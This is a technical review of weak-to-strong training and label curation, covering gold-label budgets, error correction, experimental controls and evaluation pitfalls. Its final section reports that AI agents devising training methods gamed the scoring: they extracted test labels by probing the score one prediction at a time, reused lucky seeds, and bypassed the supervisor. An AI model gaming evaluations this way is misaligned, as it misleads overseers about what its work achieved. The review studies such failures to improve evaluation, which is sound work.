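The proof treats a model's behaviour as a mixture of hidden concepts, such as different personas. It makes four main assumptions:

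- The questions are the same before and after alignment.
- Alignment changes only how often the strong model uses each concept. Once it uses the right concept, its answers are already as good as gold ones.
- The supervisor's labels contain a bias that the strong model does not know about.
- Nobody observes the concepts, or gold answers for the target task.

A weak label helps the strong model infer which concept the developer wants, but the inference can be wrong. The share of refined answers that use concept *k* is

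Σ *q*(*k*′) × P(*k* | *k*′)

where *q*(*k*′) is the share that should use concept *k*′, and P(*k* | *k*′) is the probability of inferring *k* when the right concept is *k*′. If the developer always wants a formal persona and the model infers it correctly 85 per cent of the time, 15 per cent of the new labels will have the wrong persona. Producing a million labels instead of a thousand does not change that share. Naive training also fails in this model, because it mixes the supervisor's bias with the strong model's old habits.

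The result proves that some error remains, but it may be small. In one example, the share of answers with a wrong concept shrinks roughly as exp(−*c*Δ²), where *c* is a constant. Δ is the distance between the weak answers the strong model would expect under the wrong concept and those the supervisor gives. Distinct concepts are therefore easy to tell apart, but the error is large when the supervisor's bias makes its labels look like those of a different concept.

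Somerstep and colleagues propose an alternative that does reach the target in their model as data accumulate:

1. Estimate the concepts, and the answers that go with each, from the strong model's ordinary outputs.
2. Estimate the concepts in the weak labels and how often each one occurs.
3. Match each weak concept to the nearest one from step 1.
4. Combine the strong model's answers for each concept with the frequencies from step 2.

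This works if the data determine the concepts uniquely and the supervisor's bias is smaller than the distance between concepts, so that step 3 makes the right matches. The paper calls the procedure idealised and says it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

A small test used GPT-4o-mini as the strong model and a persona as the target. Naive training made the model's answers less accurate. Refinement preserved accuracy but only partly transferred the persona. The alternative grouped the strong model's outputs into clusters and trained on the cluster closest to the weak labels, which preserved accuracy and transferred the persona. The test suited the method because the researchers set up the strong model as a mixture of a desirable and an undesirable persona.

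The proof does not directly cover selective training or iterative refinement, which add information from a gold-trained classifier or a judge. It also omits the most important failure for those methods, in which the student has the right concept but lacks the knowledge needed to answer.

### Which safeguard addresses which failure

| Failure | Safeguard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The student repeats a mistake it was trained on | Relabel with a student trained on other examples | The same mistake occurs throughout the data |
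| The student is confidently wrong | Check its answers with a gold-trained classifier or a judge | The classifier fails on new tasks, or the judge shares the mistake |
| Confidence rises with each round | Recalibrate before applying a threshold | The ranking of the most confident answers is still worse |
| A bad round spoils much of the dataset | Cap replacements and retrain from the pretrained model | Errors build up slowly over many rounds |
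| Too many rounds erase useful signal | Stop when accuracy on a gold sample peaks | The sample lacks the hard cases |
| The student infers the wrong task | Provide gold examples of the intended behaviour | The examples fit more than one reading of the task |

Using separate students gives less protection against their errors as training continues. *CLS* (2022), which has two image classifiers label data for each other, found that their labels became more alike over time, although some differences remained. The cap on replacements also protects less over many rounds, since at 15 per cent a round, six rounds could still replace 90 per cent of the labels.

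Recalibration needs few or no labels after the first round. Sumit and colleagues calibrated the starting model with gold labels, then rescaled each later model's confidence so that its average entropy on unlabelled questions matched the starting model's. In all but one version of their experiment, this worked almost as well as recalibrating with gold labels. Rescaling corrects the general rise in confidence but cannot identify which confident answers are wrong.

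A model's own judgement is a poor check on labels when it knows little about the subject. *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (Asano, Kozuno and Baba, 2025) uses a language model only to make a rough first division of the data into positive and negative examples. A separate classifier then learns from the features that distinguish the two groups and relabels the data, and the process repeats. This improved accuracy on tasks such as classifying patents and protein structures, including some where the language model's attempts to correct itself gave no gain. The first division has to be better than chance, and the classifier could still mistake a consistent error in it for a real pattern.

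Gold labels are the most direct protection against a student reinforcing its own errors. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* recommends including a minimum number of them in every training batch, so that each update uses some labels that do not depend on the student's earlier answers. Gold labels can correct a mistake about sarcasm only if some of them are for sarcastic reviews.

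## Spending a small number of gold labels

A developer with a few hundred gold labels can use them to set a filter's cut-off, train a model to predict which weak labels are correct, measure the supervisor's errors, train the student or test the finished model. Some choices are impossible to make well without any gold labels, however much unlabelled data the developer has.

### Two worlds that look the same without gold labels

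Li and Cai prove this with two supervisors and two imaginary worlds. Every example has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, each equal to +1 or −1 at random. Supervisor 1 gives the label 2*u* + *z* + *v*, and supervisor 2 gives −2*u* + *z* − *v*. The right answer is *u*/2 + *v* in the first world and −*u*/2 − *v* in the second.

The student can represent *u* and *z* but not *v*. It learns 2*u* + *z* when trained on supervisor 1 and −2*u* + *z* when trained on supervisor 2. The examples, the weak labels and the trained students are identical in both worlds, so the developer cannot use them to determine which world is real.

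Suppose the student trains on a weighted average of the two labels, with weight *w* on supervisor 1. It then learns 2(2*w* − 1)*u* + *z*, and its mean squared error in the first world is

(2(2*w* − 1) − 1/2)² + 2

The 2 comes from *z*, which the student wrongly includes, and *v*, which it cannot represent. The error is lowest at *w* = 5/8 in the first world and at *w* = 3/8 in the second.

| Weights on the two supervisors | Error in the first world | Error in the second world |
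|---|---|---|
| 5/8 and 3/8 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 3/8 and 5/8 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

Without gold labels, no rule for choosing weights can guarantee an expected error below 2.25 in both worlds. The developer cannot even tell whether to train a student. If the developer uses only supervisor 1, the student's error is 1 higher than the supervisor's in the first world and 3 lower in the second.

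The developer can tell the two worlds apart with a few gold labels by multiplying each gold answer by that example's *u* and averaging the results. The average tends towards 1/2 in the first world and −1/2 in the second. Choosing weights from this average adds an expected 1/*n* to the error, where *n* is the number of gold labels. With four gold labels, the expected extra error is 0.25, the same as with equal weights. It falls to 0.04 with 25 labels and 0.01 with 100.

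For *m* supervisors, Li and Cai bound the expected extra error by

*v*²(*m* − 1)/*n*

where *v*² here is an upper limit on the average squared gold answer for any input. The cost in gold labels therefore depends on how many supervisors there are to choose between, and a student with a richer representation does not need more of them. Up to a constant factor, no method can do better in the worst case.

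### Why the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one

Li and Cai also show that a supervisor's accuracy is a poor measure of its value to a student. For the kind of student in the example, which learns the closest fit it can represent, the error after training on one supervisor is

student's error = error after training on gold labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

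The student copies supervisors' mistakes that follow a pattern it can learn and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student's error is higher when the supervisors' largest mistakes follow a learnable pattern. A developer who picks the most accurate supervisor may therefore pick one whose few mistakes are all easy to copy.

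These results cover squared error and linear students, such as an output layer trained on a frozen model with fixed settings. They concern weights assigned to whole supervisors, so they don't help decide which individual labels to keep. All the experiments use simulated data. How many gold labels a fully fine-tuned language model would need is an open question.

The theory also assumes that the gold labels come from a random sample, which can miss rare cases. A type of case that makes up 1 per cent of the pool is missing from about 37 per cent of random samples of 100.

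### Estimating error rates by class

Supervisors often mislabel one class at a higher rate than another. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pieces of code are unsafe, and a supervisor labels 30 per cent of the unsafe ones "safe" and 10 per cent of the safe ones "unsafe".

| | Labelled "safe" | Labelled "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Really safe | 720 | 80 |
| Really unsafe | 60 | 140 |

Of the 780 "safe" labels, 60 (7.7 per cent) are wrong, compared with 80 (36 per cent) of the 220 "unsafe" labels. Filtering out all the "unsafe" labels as unreliable would raise the share of correct labels from 86 to 92 per cent, but would also remove 70 per cent of the truly unsafe cases.

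Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, use such error rates to correct the training loss and keep every example. They call the method gold loss correction:

1. Train a classifier on the weak labels, so that it predicts which weak label an example will get.
2. Run it on the gold examples. For each true class, average its predicted probabilities to estimate how often the supervisor gives each label.
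3. Train a new student on everything. For weakly labelled examples, convert its prediction of the true class into a prediction of the weak label before computing the loss. For gold examples, use the ordinary loss.

In the code example, a student that gives a case probability *p* of being unsafe predicts the weak label "unsafe" with probability 0.7*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*). If the supervisor labels 70 per cent of a certain kind of case "unsafe", the best fit is *p* = 1. The student then learns that all these cases are unsafe, although the supervisor labelled 30 per cent of them "safe".

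This works only if the supervisor is about equally likely to miss any unsafe case. Suppose it catches all the openly unsafe code and misses all the disguised unsafe code, which makes up 30 per cent of the unsafe cases. The error rate for the class is still 30 per cent, but every disguised case is labelled "safe". The best fit for those cases is then *p* = 0, so the correction doesn't fix the supervisor's errors on them.

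Small gold samples also give rough estimates. A random sample of 200 contains about 40 unsafe cases, so the 30 per cent figure has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/40), or 7 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 44 per cent, and the share of "safe" labels that are wrong could be from 4 to 11 per cent. Halving the standard error would take 800 gold labels.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on labels from weak image classifiers. These labels were correct for 40 per cent of images in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 7 per cent in CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Each training set has 50,000 images. The table gives the student's error rate as a percentage.

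| Dataset | Gold labels | Gold labels alone | All labels, no correction | All labels, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 62.9 | 28.3 | 26.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 39.6 | 27.1 | 21.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 31.3 | 25.9 | 19.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | 82.4 | 71.1 | 68.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 67.3 | 66.0 | 56.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12,500 | 52.2 | 56.9 | 40.8 |

With 500 gold labels, the correction helped by only 1.4 points. It did far better on artificial errors that matched its assumption. When the researchers switched labels from one class to another at fixed rates, the correction cut the average error on CIFAR-10 from 53.3 to 6.6 per cent with 2,500 gold labels. The weak classifiers' labels were also easier to handle than a real supervisor's, because the researchers drew them at random from flattened probabilities, which made many of the errors random.

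### Learning a weight for each example

Gold labels can also set a weight for every weak example during training. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, ask at each step whether learning from an example would lower the loss on a small gold set. The weight is proportional to

max(0, *g*ᵢ · *g*)

where *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the weak example's loss and *g* is the average gradient on the gold set. An example that pushes the student in the same direction as the gold labels gets a high weight, and one that pushes the other way gets none. Training takes about three times as long as usual.

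In one test, Ren and colleagues changed 40 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels to a single class and used ten gold images per class. Training with learned example weights gave 86.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.2 per cent for ordinary training that was stopped early and followed by fine-tuning on the same gold images. Reweighting worked fairly well with 15 gold images in total and stopped improving after about 100, while fine-tuning caught up at around 1,000.

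Gold labels added much less when the errors were spread randomly over all classes. Learned weights reached 86.9 per cent accuracy with 1,000 gold images, but random weights reached 86.1 with none. Hendrycks and colleagues also got poor results with the method. On CIFAR-100, its average error was 70.0 per cent, compared with 54.4 with no correction and 30.2 with gold loss correction.

Learned weights can in principle handle disguised unsafe code, where per-class correction fails, because each example gets its own weight. But the gold set has to include some disguised cases, or the gradient from the gold examples won't oppose the wrong labels.

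### Training on weak labels first and gold labels second

The most direct use of gold labels is to train the student on them. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to split a labelling budget between weak and gold labels. Using only tasks with two possible answers, they trained Llama-3 8B first on weak labels from the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and then on gold labels for other examples.

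Prices are in an invented currency in which a gold label costs $1 and a weak one usually costs $0.10. Averaged over five datasets, the best strategy fell into three regimes:

- Up to $64, it was best to buy only weak labels. The developer cannot afford enough labels of either kind to finish learning the task, so quantity matters most.
- From $256 to $512, it was best to buy both. Weak labels teach the student most of what they can, and gold labels then add more per dollar.
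- From $1,024, it was best to buy only gold labels.

A second set of results, averaged over three of the datasets, gives the best mix at each budget. "Uncertain cases" means that the developer bought gold labels for the examples where the student's probability was closest to 0.5 after the weak stage.

| Budget | Accuracy, weak labels at $0.10 | Weak share of labels | Accuracy, gold labels on uncertain cases | Accuracy, weak labels at $0.50 | Weak share of labels |
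|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 70% | 56% | 90% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | 79% | 63% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 82% | 80% | 0% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 87% | 87% | 0% |

The shares are percentages of the number of labels, not of the budget. At $257, a mix that is 90 per cent weak contains roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 gold ones, so about half the money goes on gold. At $1,025, weak labels make up 30 per cent of the mix but account for only about 4 per cent of the money.

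If errors are random, the formula *n*(1 − 2*e*)² implies that weak labels at a tenth of the price of gold are the better buy at any budget, provided the supervisor is right more than about 66 per cent of the time. If the supervisor was at least that accurate, random errors alone would not explain the switch to gold. The switch would suggest that the student had begun to learn the supervisor's systematic errors, which more weak labels could not correct.

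Choosing uncertain cases helped only at a budget of $257, where accuracy rose from 77 to 79 per cent. That gain could be due to chance, since there were only three runs and the standard deviation was 1 to 2 points. It also disappeared when weak labels cost $0.50. Putting two weakly labelled examples in the prompt during training was cheaper and helped more, raising accuracy from 70 to 75 per cent at a budget of $65.

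Uncertainty sampling can also miss errors, because it selects the cases the student is uncertain about and some of the student's errors are confident. If the weak stage has trained the student to label sarcastic praise as positive, the student will be confident about sarcastic reviews, and the rule will not select them for gold labeling.

The budgets exclude the 8,000 gold labels that Mallen and Belrose used to train the supervisor. At their price for gold labels, these would cost about twice the largest budget in the study. Their figures therefore apply best when a supervisor already exists, or when hurried people provide the weak labels.

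Stronger students may need far fewer gold labels. On MMLU, 256 gold labels elicited most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge but did not reliably do so for the 8B model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92 per cent with about ten gold labels, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, though its earlier training to answer questions probably helped.

### Newer evidence on mixing and selecting

Three studies from 2026 test similar mixtures on social-media posts. In all three, a large language model supplies the weak labels and the student is a small classifier, whereas the student is usually the larger model. The studies are still informative about how gold and weak labels combine.

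Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, adapted a hate-speech classifier to new datasets. They kept weak labels with a confidence of at least 0.85 and added gold labels in batches of 200. After each batch, they retrained the student on all the labels, using the gold label for any example that had both kinds. With 200 randomly chosen gold labels alone, the average AUC over six tests was 0.765, and with 2,000 it was 0.891. The next table shows how much the weak labels added.

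| Supervisor | Supervisor's own AUC | Gain with 200 gold labels | Gain with 2,000 gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.874 | 0.100 | 0.008 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.873 | 0.113 | 0.016 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.654 | 0.032 | −0.003 |

OLMo-1B is the closest to a weak supervisor. In five of the six tests it did worse than the student that had not been trained on the target, and 41 per cent of its confident labels were wrong. Its labels still helped when gold labels were scarce, but with 2,000 gold labels they were slightly harmful, much as in the regime where Mallen and Belrose bought only gold labels.

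Which examples received gold labels mattered less. With Llama-3 as supervisor and 200 gold labels, five selection rules, including random choice, gave average AUCs within 0.01 of one another. This is surprising, because some rules were much better at finding errors. The supervisor's labels were wrong for 39.7 per cent of the examples on which it and the student disagreed most, compared with 25.5 per cent of a random selection. One rule did reduce the number of gold labels needed on one of the three target datasets. Selecting the examples on which the supervisor was least confident took 800 gold labels to match the best result available without any, while random choice took 1,200 or 1,600.

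Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, tried four selection rules on German TikTok comments about immigration, and none reliably beat random choice. Picking the comments with the highest entropy in the student's predictions gave the best summary score in 11 of 12 comparisons, but its lead over random choice was typically about 0.01. They caution that they had already filtered the pool to relevant comments, which limits how much a selection rule can help.

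In that study, a human label cost 8.3 cents and a GPT-5.2 label about 0.1 cents, a higher price ratio than Mallen and Belrose assumed. For three of four student models, training on 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels ($28) worked better than training on 3,800 human labels ($316). But each human training label came from a single crowd worker, and these workers often disagreed, so neither set was gold. Students trained on GPT-5.2 labels also made more of their errors with high confidence.

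Combining gold and weak labels in one training set can waste the gold ones. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) had 1,497 gold labels and 11,451 weak labels from Llama-3.3-70B. Three of four student models did worse when trained on the combined set than on the gold labels alone. The largest drop in F1 was from 95.4 to 93.2, almost exactly the score with weak labels only. Gold labels made up 12 per cent of the combined set, so the student mostly learned the task as Llama had labelled it. The natural remedy is to train on the gold labels last or give them more weight.

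A developer can also use gold labels to replace doubtful weak ones. *ACT as Human* (2025) recommends first measuring the supervisor's error rate, then having people relabel that share of the data plus a buffer of about 10 per cent. The buffer is needed because the method for finding errors misses some. On four of six datasets, this worked nearly as well as training on fully correct labels. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly sends each example to a model or a person according to calibrated uncertainty thresholds, with a guarantee on the overall error. Both approaches need many gold labels. If a supervisor is wrong on 15 per cent of 10,000 examples, people would have to relabel at least 1,500.

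### Dividing a gold budget

The test set should come first, because without it the developer cannot tell whether any other use of gold labels helped. If the student is right 80 per cent of the time, 100 test labels measure its accuracy with a standard error of 4 percentage points, 400 with 2 points and 1,600 with 1 point. Kurniawan and colleagues kept 400 of their 1,897 gold labels (21 per cent) for testing. Hakimi and colleagues kept 1,200 of 5,000 human-labelled comments (24 per cent), each judged by at least three people, and used 15 per cent of those to decide when to stop training.

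The next use for gold labels is calibration. Checking one cut-off against a 10 per cent error target takes 60 to 300 gold labels, depending on the method and the number of errors found. Weighting a few supervisors may take about a hundred, if Li and Cai's theory is a fair guide. Estimating error rates for a rare class takes several hundred.

Gold labels used to measure the supervisor's errors can later train the student, because those errors don't depend on what the student learns. Gold loss correction uses the same labels for both purposes. Once the student has trained on these labels, they are unsuitable for calibrating its confidence, which will be too high on examples it has already seen. Test labels should be used only for testing, not for choosing between supervisors. Kurniawan and colleagues made that choice using 400 gold labels from the training pool rather than the test set.

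With 1,000 gold labels, a reasonable starting point is to use 400 for testing, 300 first for measuring the supervisor and then for training the student, and 300, bought after the weak stage, for training alone. With 200, most should go to testing and calibration, and a few dozen to training if the student is strong enough to learn from so few. These numbers are rough because none of these studies compared splits among all three uses.

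The exact split may not matter much. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) divided a budget between labels for supervised fine-tuning and labels for reinforcement learning. A wide range of splits came within 2 to 10 per cent of the best result, and experiments on small models identified that range for larger ones. A developer could likewise try several splits on a small student first.

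How the developer draws each sample matters more. The developer can use uncertain or disputed cases for training labels, but labels for testing and calibration have to come from a random sample of the cases they are meant to describe. In the hate-speech study, the disputed cases would have given an estimate of about 40 per cent for the supervisor's error rate, compared with about 25 per cent from a random sample. Even a random sample represents only the source it was drawn from. In the official test set of one of the hate-speech datasets, certain hashtags went with hate speech at a different rate than in the source of the gold labels. On that test set, students trained with 2,000 gold labels had an AUC of at most 0.683, while the Llama-3 supervisor had 0.763.

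## Checking that a gain came from the curation

Besides changing the share of correct labels, a filter can change how many examples the student sees and how hard they are. Building the filter may also require gold labels that a naive student never gets. Any of these differences can affect the student's score, so researchers need extra training runs that change one thing at a time to measure what the curation itself contributed.

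### Comparisons that separate the effects

The basic control is a student trained on the same number of weak labels, chosen at random, so that the size of the training set can't explain the gain. In Guo and Yang's HellaSwag experiment, for example, Llama2-13B's gain from filtering disappeared once the filtered set was no larger than the naive one, so the gain seems to have come from the extra copies of each question.

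Filters often keep a larger share of easy examples than hard ones, and easy examples may train a student better regardless of their labels. Researchers can control for this by training a second student on a random sample with the same proportions of easy and hard examples as the filtered set. If the second student does as well as the one trained on the filtered set, the filter's scores added nothing beyond selecting more easy examples.

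Another control is a student trained on the filtered examples with gold labels. Comparing it with the student trained on their weak labels shows how much the remaining label errors reduce performance. Comparing it with a student trained on gold labels for random examples shows whether the choice of examples helps even when every label is right.

In the last control, the developer trains a student directly on any gold labels the method used. If this student performs as well as the one trained on the curated weak labels, the developer did not need the weak labels.

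### The controls in chess

Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran most of these controls on their chess puzzles, with Qwen3-0.6B as supervisor and 50,000 puzzles per student. Each Lichess puzzle has a difficulty rating, and the trust function favoured puzzles with low ratings. For the difficulty control, they sorted puzzles into rating bands and sampled at random within each band, matching the band's share of the filtered set. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved.

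| Student | Random, weak labels | Matched for difficulty, weak labels | Filtered, weak labels | Filtered, gold labels | Random, gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1 | 24.8 | 25.4 | 24.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 29.7 | 35.4 | 35.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 32.7 | 38.0 | 36.2 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 35.9 | 44.1 | 43.6 | 39.9 |

Easier puzzles account for 2.7 of the 3.3 points that the smallest student gained from filtering, and 2.7 of the 8.4 that the 4B student gained. They explain none of the gain for the two largest students, which did worse on the matched puzzles than on random ones. The supervisor probably labels easy puzzles more accurately, so the 2.7 points may partly reflect better labels.

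The other columns give a rough breakdown of each student's gain over naive training in three steps. The first replaces weak labels with gold ones on random puzzles, the second switches to the filtered puzzles, and the third restores the supervisor's labels.

| Student | Correct labels | Choice of puzzles | Supervisor's labels put back | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.9 | +1.8 | +0.6 | +3.3 |
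| Qwen3-4B | +9.3 | −1.0 | +0.1 | +8.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +3.3 | −0.8 | +1.8 | +4.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | +1.8 | +3.7 | +0.5 | +6.0 |

The 4B student gained because its labels were cleaner, but the 14B student gained mostly from the choice of puzzles, which helped even when all the labels were gold. The chosen puzzles are unlikely to have helped by being easier, since easier puzzles with weak labels lowered the 14B student's score. Training a student on the difficulty-matched puzzles with gold labels would test this directly, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues report no such run.

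In the column for the supervisor's own labels, replacing the labels marked wrong with the dataset's moves lowered all four scores. This is odd, because gold labels should not make a student worse. The replaced labels made up 4.7 per cent of the filtered set, or about 2,400 puzzles. To find out why the scores fell, the researchers used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate the position after each disputed move and after the dataset's move. The supervisor's move was often stronger, and 66.1 per cent of the disputed moves led to a winning checkmate. Many of the labels marked wrong were therefore good moves missing from an incomplete answer key.

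Most of these drops are too small to be reliable on their own. The published scores imply a test of about 14,600 puzzles, so each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and the paper reports one score per setting. Only the 8B student's drop of 1.8 points is clearly larger than we would expect from chance in the test sample.

Answer keys cause similar trouble in other subjects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic grading, cites a study that built a set of wrong labels from model answers that had been marked incorrect. Inspection showed that 16.4 per cent of those answers were correct. When a relabelling control gives a surprising result, a developer should check a sample of the disputed labels by hand or with a stronger tool.

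### Counting the gold labels a method uses

In chess, the best trust function used 50,000 gold labels, on top of the supervisor's 10,000. Qwen3-4B solved 38.7 per cent of the test when trained directly on 25,000 gold puzzles, but 35.4 per cent with trust filtering, so the filter was a poor use of gold labels for that student. Qwen3-14B did better with the filter, solving 44.1 per cent, compared with 39.9 per cent when trained directly on 50,000 gold puzzles, as many as the trust function used.

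Uzunoğlu and colleagues do not report this comparison for the setting where their method looks most useful, when one dataset has gold labels and another has none. For world knowledge, the natural control is a student trained on the trust function's own gold labels from MMLU and tested on the five target benchmarks. For mathematics, it would be a student trained on MATH. The paper's gold baselines use labels from the target dataset, which would not be available in this setting.

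Researchers can also use gold labels in less visible ways, to choose how many examples to keep, set a cut-off or decide when to stop training.

### Small gaps and low starting points

When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow, a small change in the student's score produces a large change in PGR. In one of Guo and Yang's comparisons on GSM8K, the supervisor scores 5.8 per cent and the ceiling is 7.4. Filtering raised the student's score from 6.2 to 6.5 per cent, which raised PGR from 0.24 to 0.43. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, that is about four more correct answers. Each student score has a standard error of about 0.65 points, equivalent to 0.4 in PGR, which is about twice the reported gain.

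Averaging PGR over several tasks lets the task with the narrowest gap dominate. With Mistral-7B supervising Llama3-8B, the gap is 1 point on GSM8K and 3 on MMLU. Reweighting beat naive training by 3.2 points on GSM8K and 0.9 on MMLU. The average PGR of the two tasks rises by 1.79, from −1.06 to 0.73. With the same four accuracies, dividing the total gain in points by the total gap gives a rise of only 1.03, from −0.38 to 0.65.

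Recovery comes out too high when the untrained student's score understates its ability. This happens in chess, where the untrained models score zero largely because they don't give a valid move. Naive training on labels that were about 93 per cent wrong took Qwen3-14B to 38.1 per cent, a recovery of 95 per cent, so most of that score evidently did not depend on correct labels. Training a student on random legal moves would show how much of the score comes from learning the format, but the paper doesn't include this control.

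A better measure of the curation is the share of the remaining gap that it closes:

share closed = (curated student − naive student) / (gold-trained student − naive student)

For the four pairs of Qwen3 models in mathematics, recovery with trust filtering was 89 to 92 per cent, but filtering closed only 38 to 73 per cent of the gap that naive training left. Those gaps were only 1.4 to 3.3 points, so the shares closed are imprecise.

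The ceiling can also be too low. Qwen3-14B's recovery in chess was 110 per cent when measured against training on gold labels for random puzzles, because that was not the best gold training available. Measured against training on gold labels for the filtered puzzles, it was 101 per cent.

### Gains that appear with random rewards

Reinforcement learning can improve some models even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each solution a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1. Training this model on filtered labels could therefore produce a large gain even if the filter was useless.

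The same rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes harmed them. Qwen's gains were much smaller on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the models' training data ended. The weak and false rewards changed accuracy on that test by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change the probability of a token. If the limit is 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, while a token at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. Updates can therefore favour habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, reasoned in code in 65 per cent of its answers before training and in over 90 per cent afterwards. Before training, its answers with code were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the rest.

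*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test problems in the pretraining data. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B for only 3.8 per cent. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also found that Qwen's starting score was probably too low, because the official chat format made it perform much worse. In a related criticism of this literature, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt, a baseline that requires no extra training.

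Memorised problems cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards could greatly improve some OLMo-2 checkpoints even with newly generated arithmetic problems. The effect depended on how far the model's pretraining had progressed. Switching from Qwen to another model family is therefore a useful precaution, but it does not guarantee that a gain came from the curation.

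This concern mostly doesn't apply to the Llama experiment of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, because naive training made that student worse. In their Qwen3 experiments, naive training produced most of the improvement, and the paper reports no run with random rewards to show how much of that improvement depended on the labels.

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. The survey recommends comparing results against a baseline trained with random rewards, using more than one model family, and testing on problems newer than the model.

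Purity is also a poor guide to what a student learns from rewards. One study that the survey covers used a model's majority answers as labels. Only 37 per cent of the labels were right, but 92 per cent of the rewards were right, because wrong solutions rarely matched the wrong labels. A filter can therefore raise purity a lot while barely changing the rewards.

### Picking the best of many runs

A researcher who tries several cut-offs and reports the one with the best test score is partly selecting for luck. Suppose 20 versions of a method are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the 20 will score about 1.9 points above the average. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 5 points, picking the best version adds 0.37 to PGR without any real improvement.

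Reinforcement learning results can vary far more than this. In one of Mao and colleagues' experiments, 16 runs with random rewards started from an accuracy of 13.5 per cent and gained 4.5 points on average, but the best run finished at 80.0 per cent. Reporting only that run would make random rewards look like a very effective training method.

Milder forms of selection are common. In a chess study, Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested every model with three ways of sampling its moves and reported each model's best result. The test is large enough that luck should add only about 0.3 points, and every method gets the same advantage. Selection biases a comparison more when only the new method gets many attempts.

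### Training methods devised by AI agents

An experiment by Wen and colleagues at Anthropic shows how fast this kind of search can go and how much checking it needs. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 proposed and tested ways to train Qwen3-4B on a much smaller model's preference labels. Two human researchers had already reached a PGR of 0.23 by tuning four earlier methods for seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

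The agents' work was largely label curation. All five methods that the researchers describe in detail include some form of it.

| PGR | What the method does with the weak labels |
|---|---|
| 0.93 | Samples examples more often when a classifier on the student's activations, trained without labels, agrees with the weak label |
| 0.78 | Estimates how error-prone the supervisor is on each example, then combines its label with the student's own preference to make a new one |
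| 0.75 | Keeps the half of the labels that best fit the student's representation, with a preference for moderate supervisor uncertainty |
| 0.68 | Trains on the supervisor's most confident half first, then on everything at a lower learning rate |
| 0.62 | Softens the labels from which a trial student learned least |

These scores do not show how much the curation contributed. The method in the top row also averages 16 trained models, presents each question's two answers in both orders, and adjusts the student until its judgements agree across them. Wen and colleagues don't report how the method's score changes without the resampling. One of the four human-tuned methods trained only on confident weak labels, so that kind of filtering scored at most 0.23.

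The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set worked as a tuning set. Some agents tried many random seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next. Some worked out test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the supervisor. The researchers found and disqualified such entries, but had not anticipated any of them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten or fewer over hundreds of hours.

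New datasets are a better test than the headline figure. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The runner-up reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, where the student predictions it relied on were much less accurate. The researchers tuned the methods' settings for each new dataset, which may have raised these scores somewhat.

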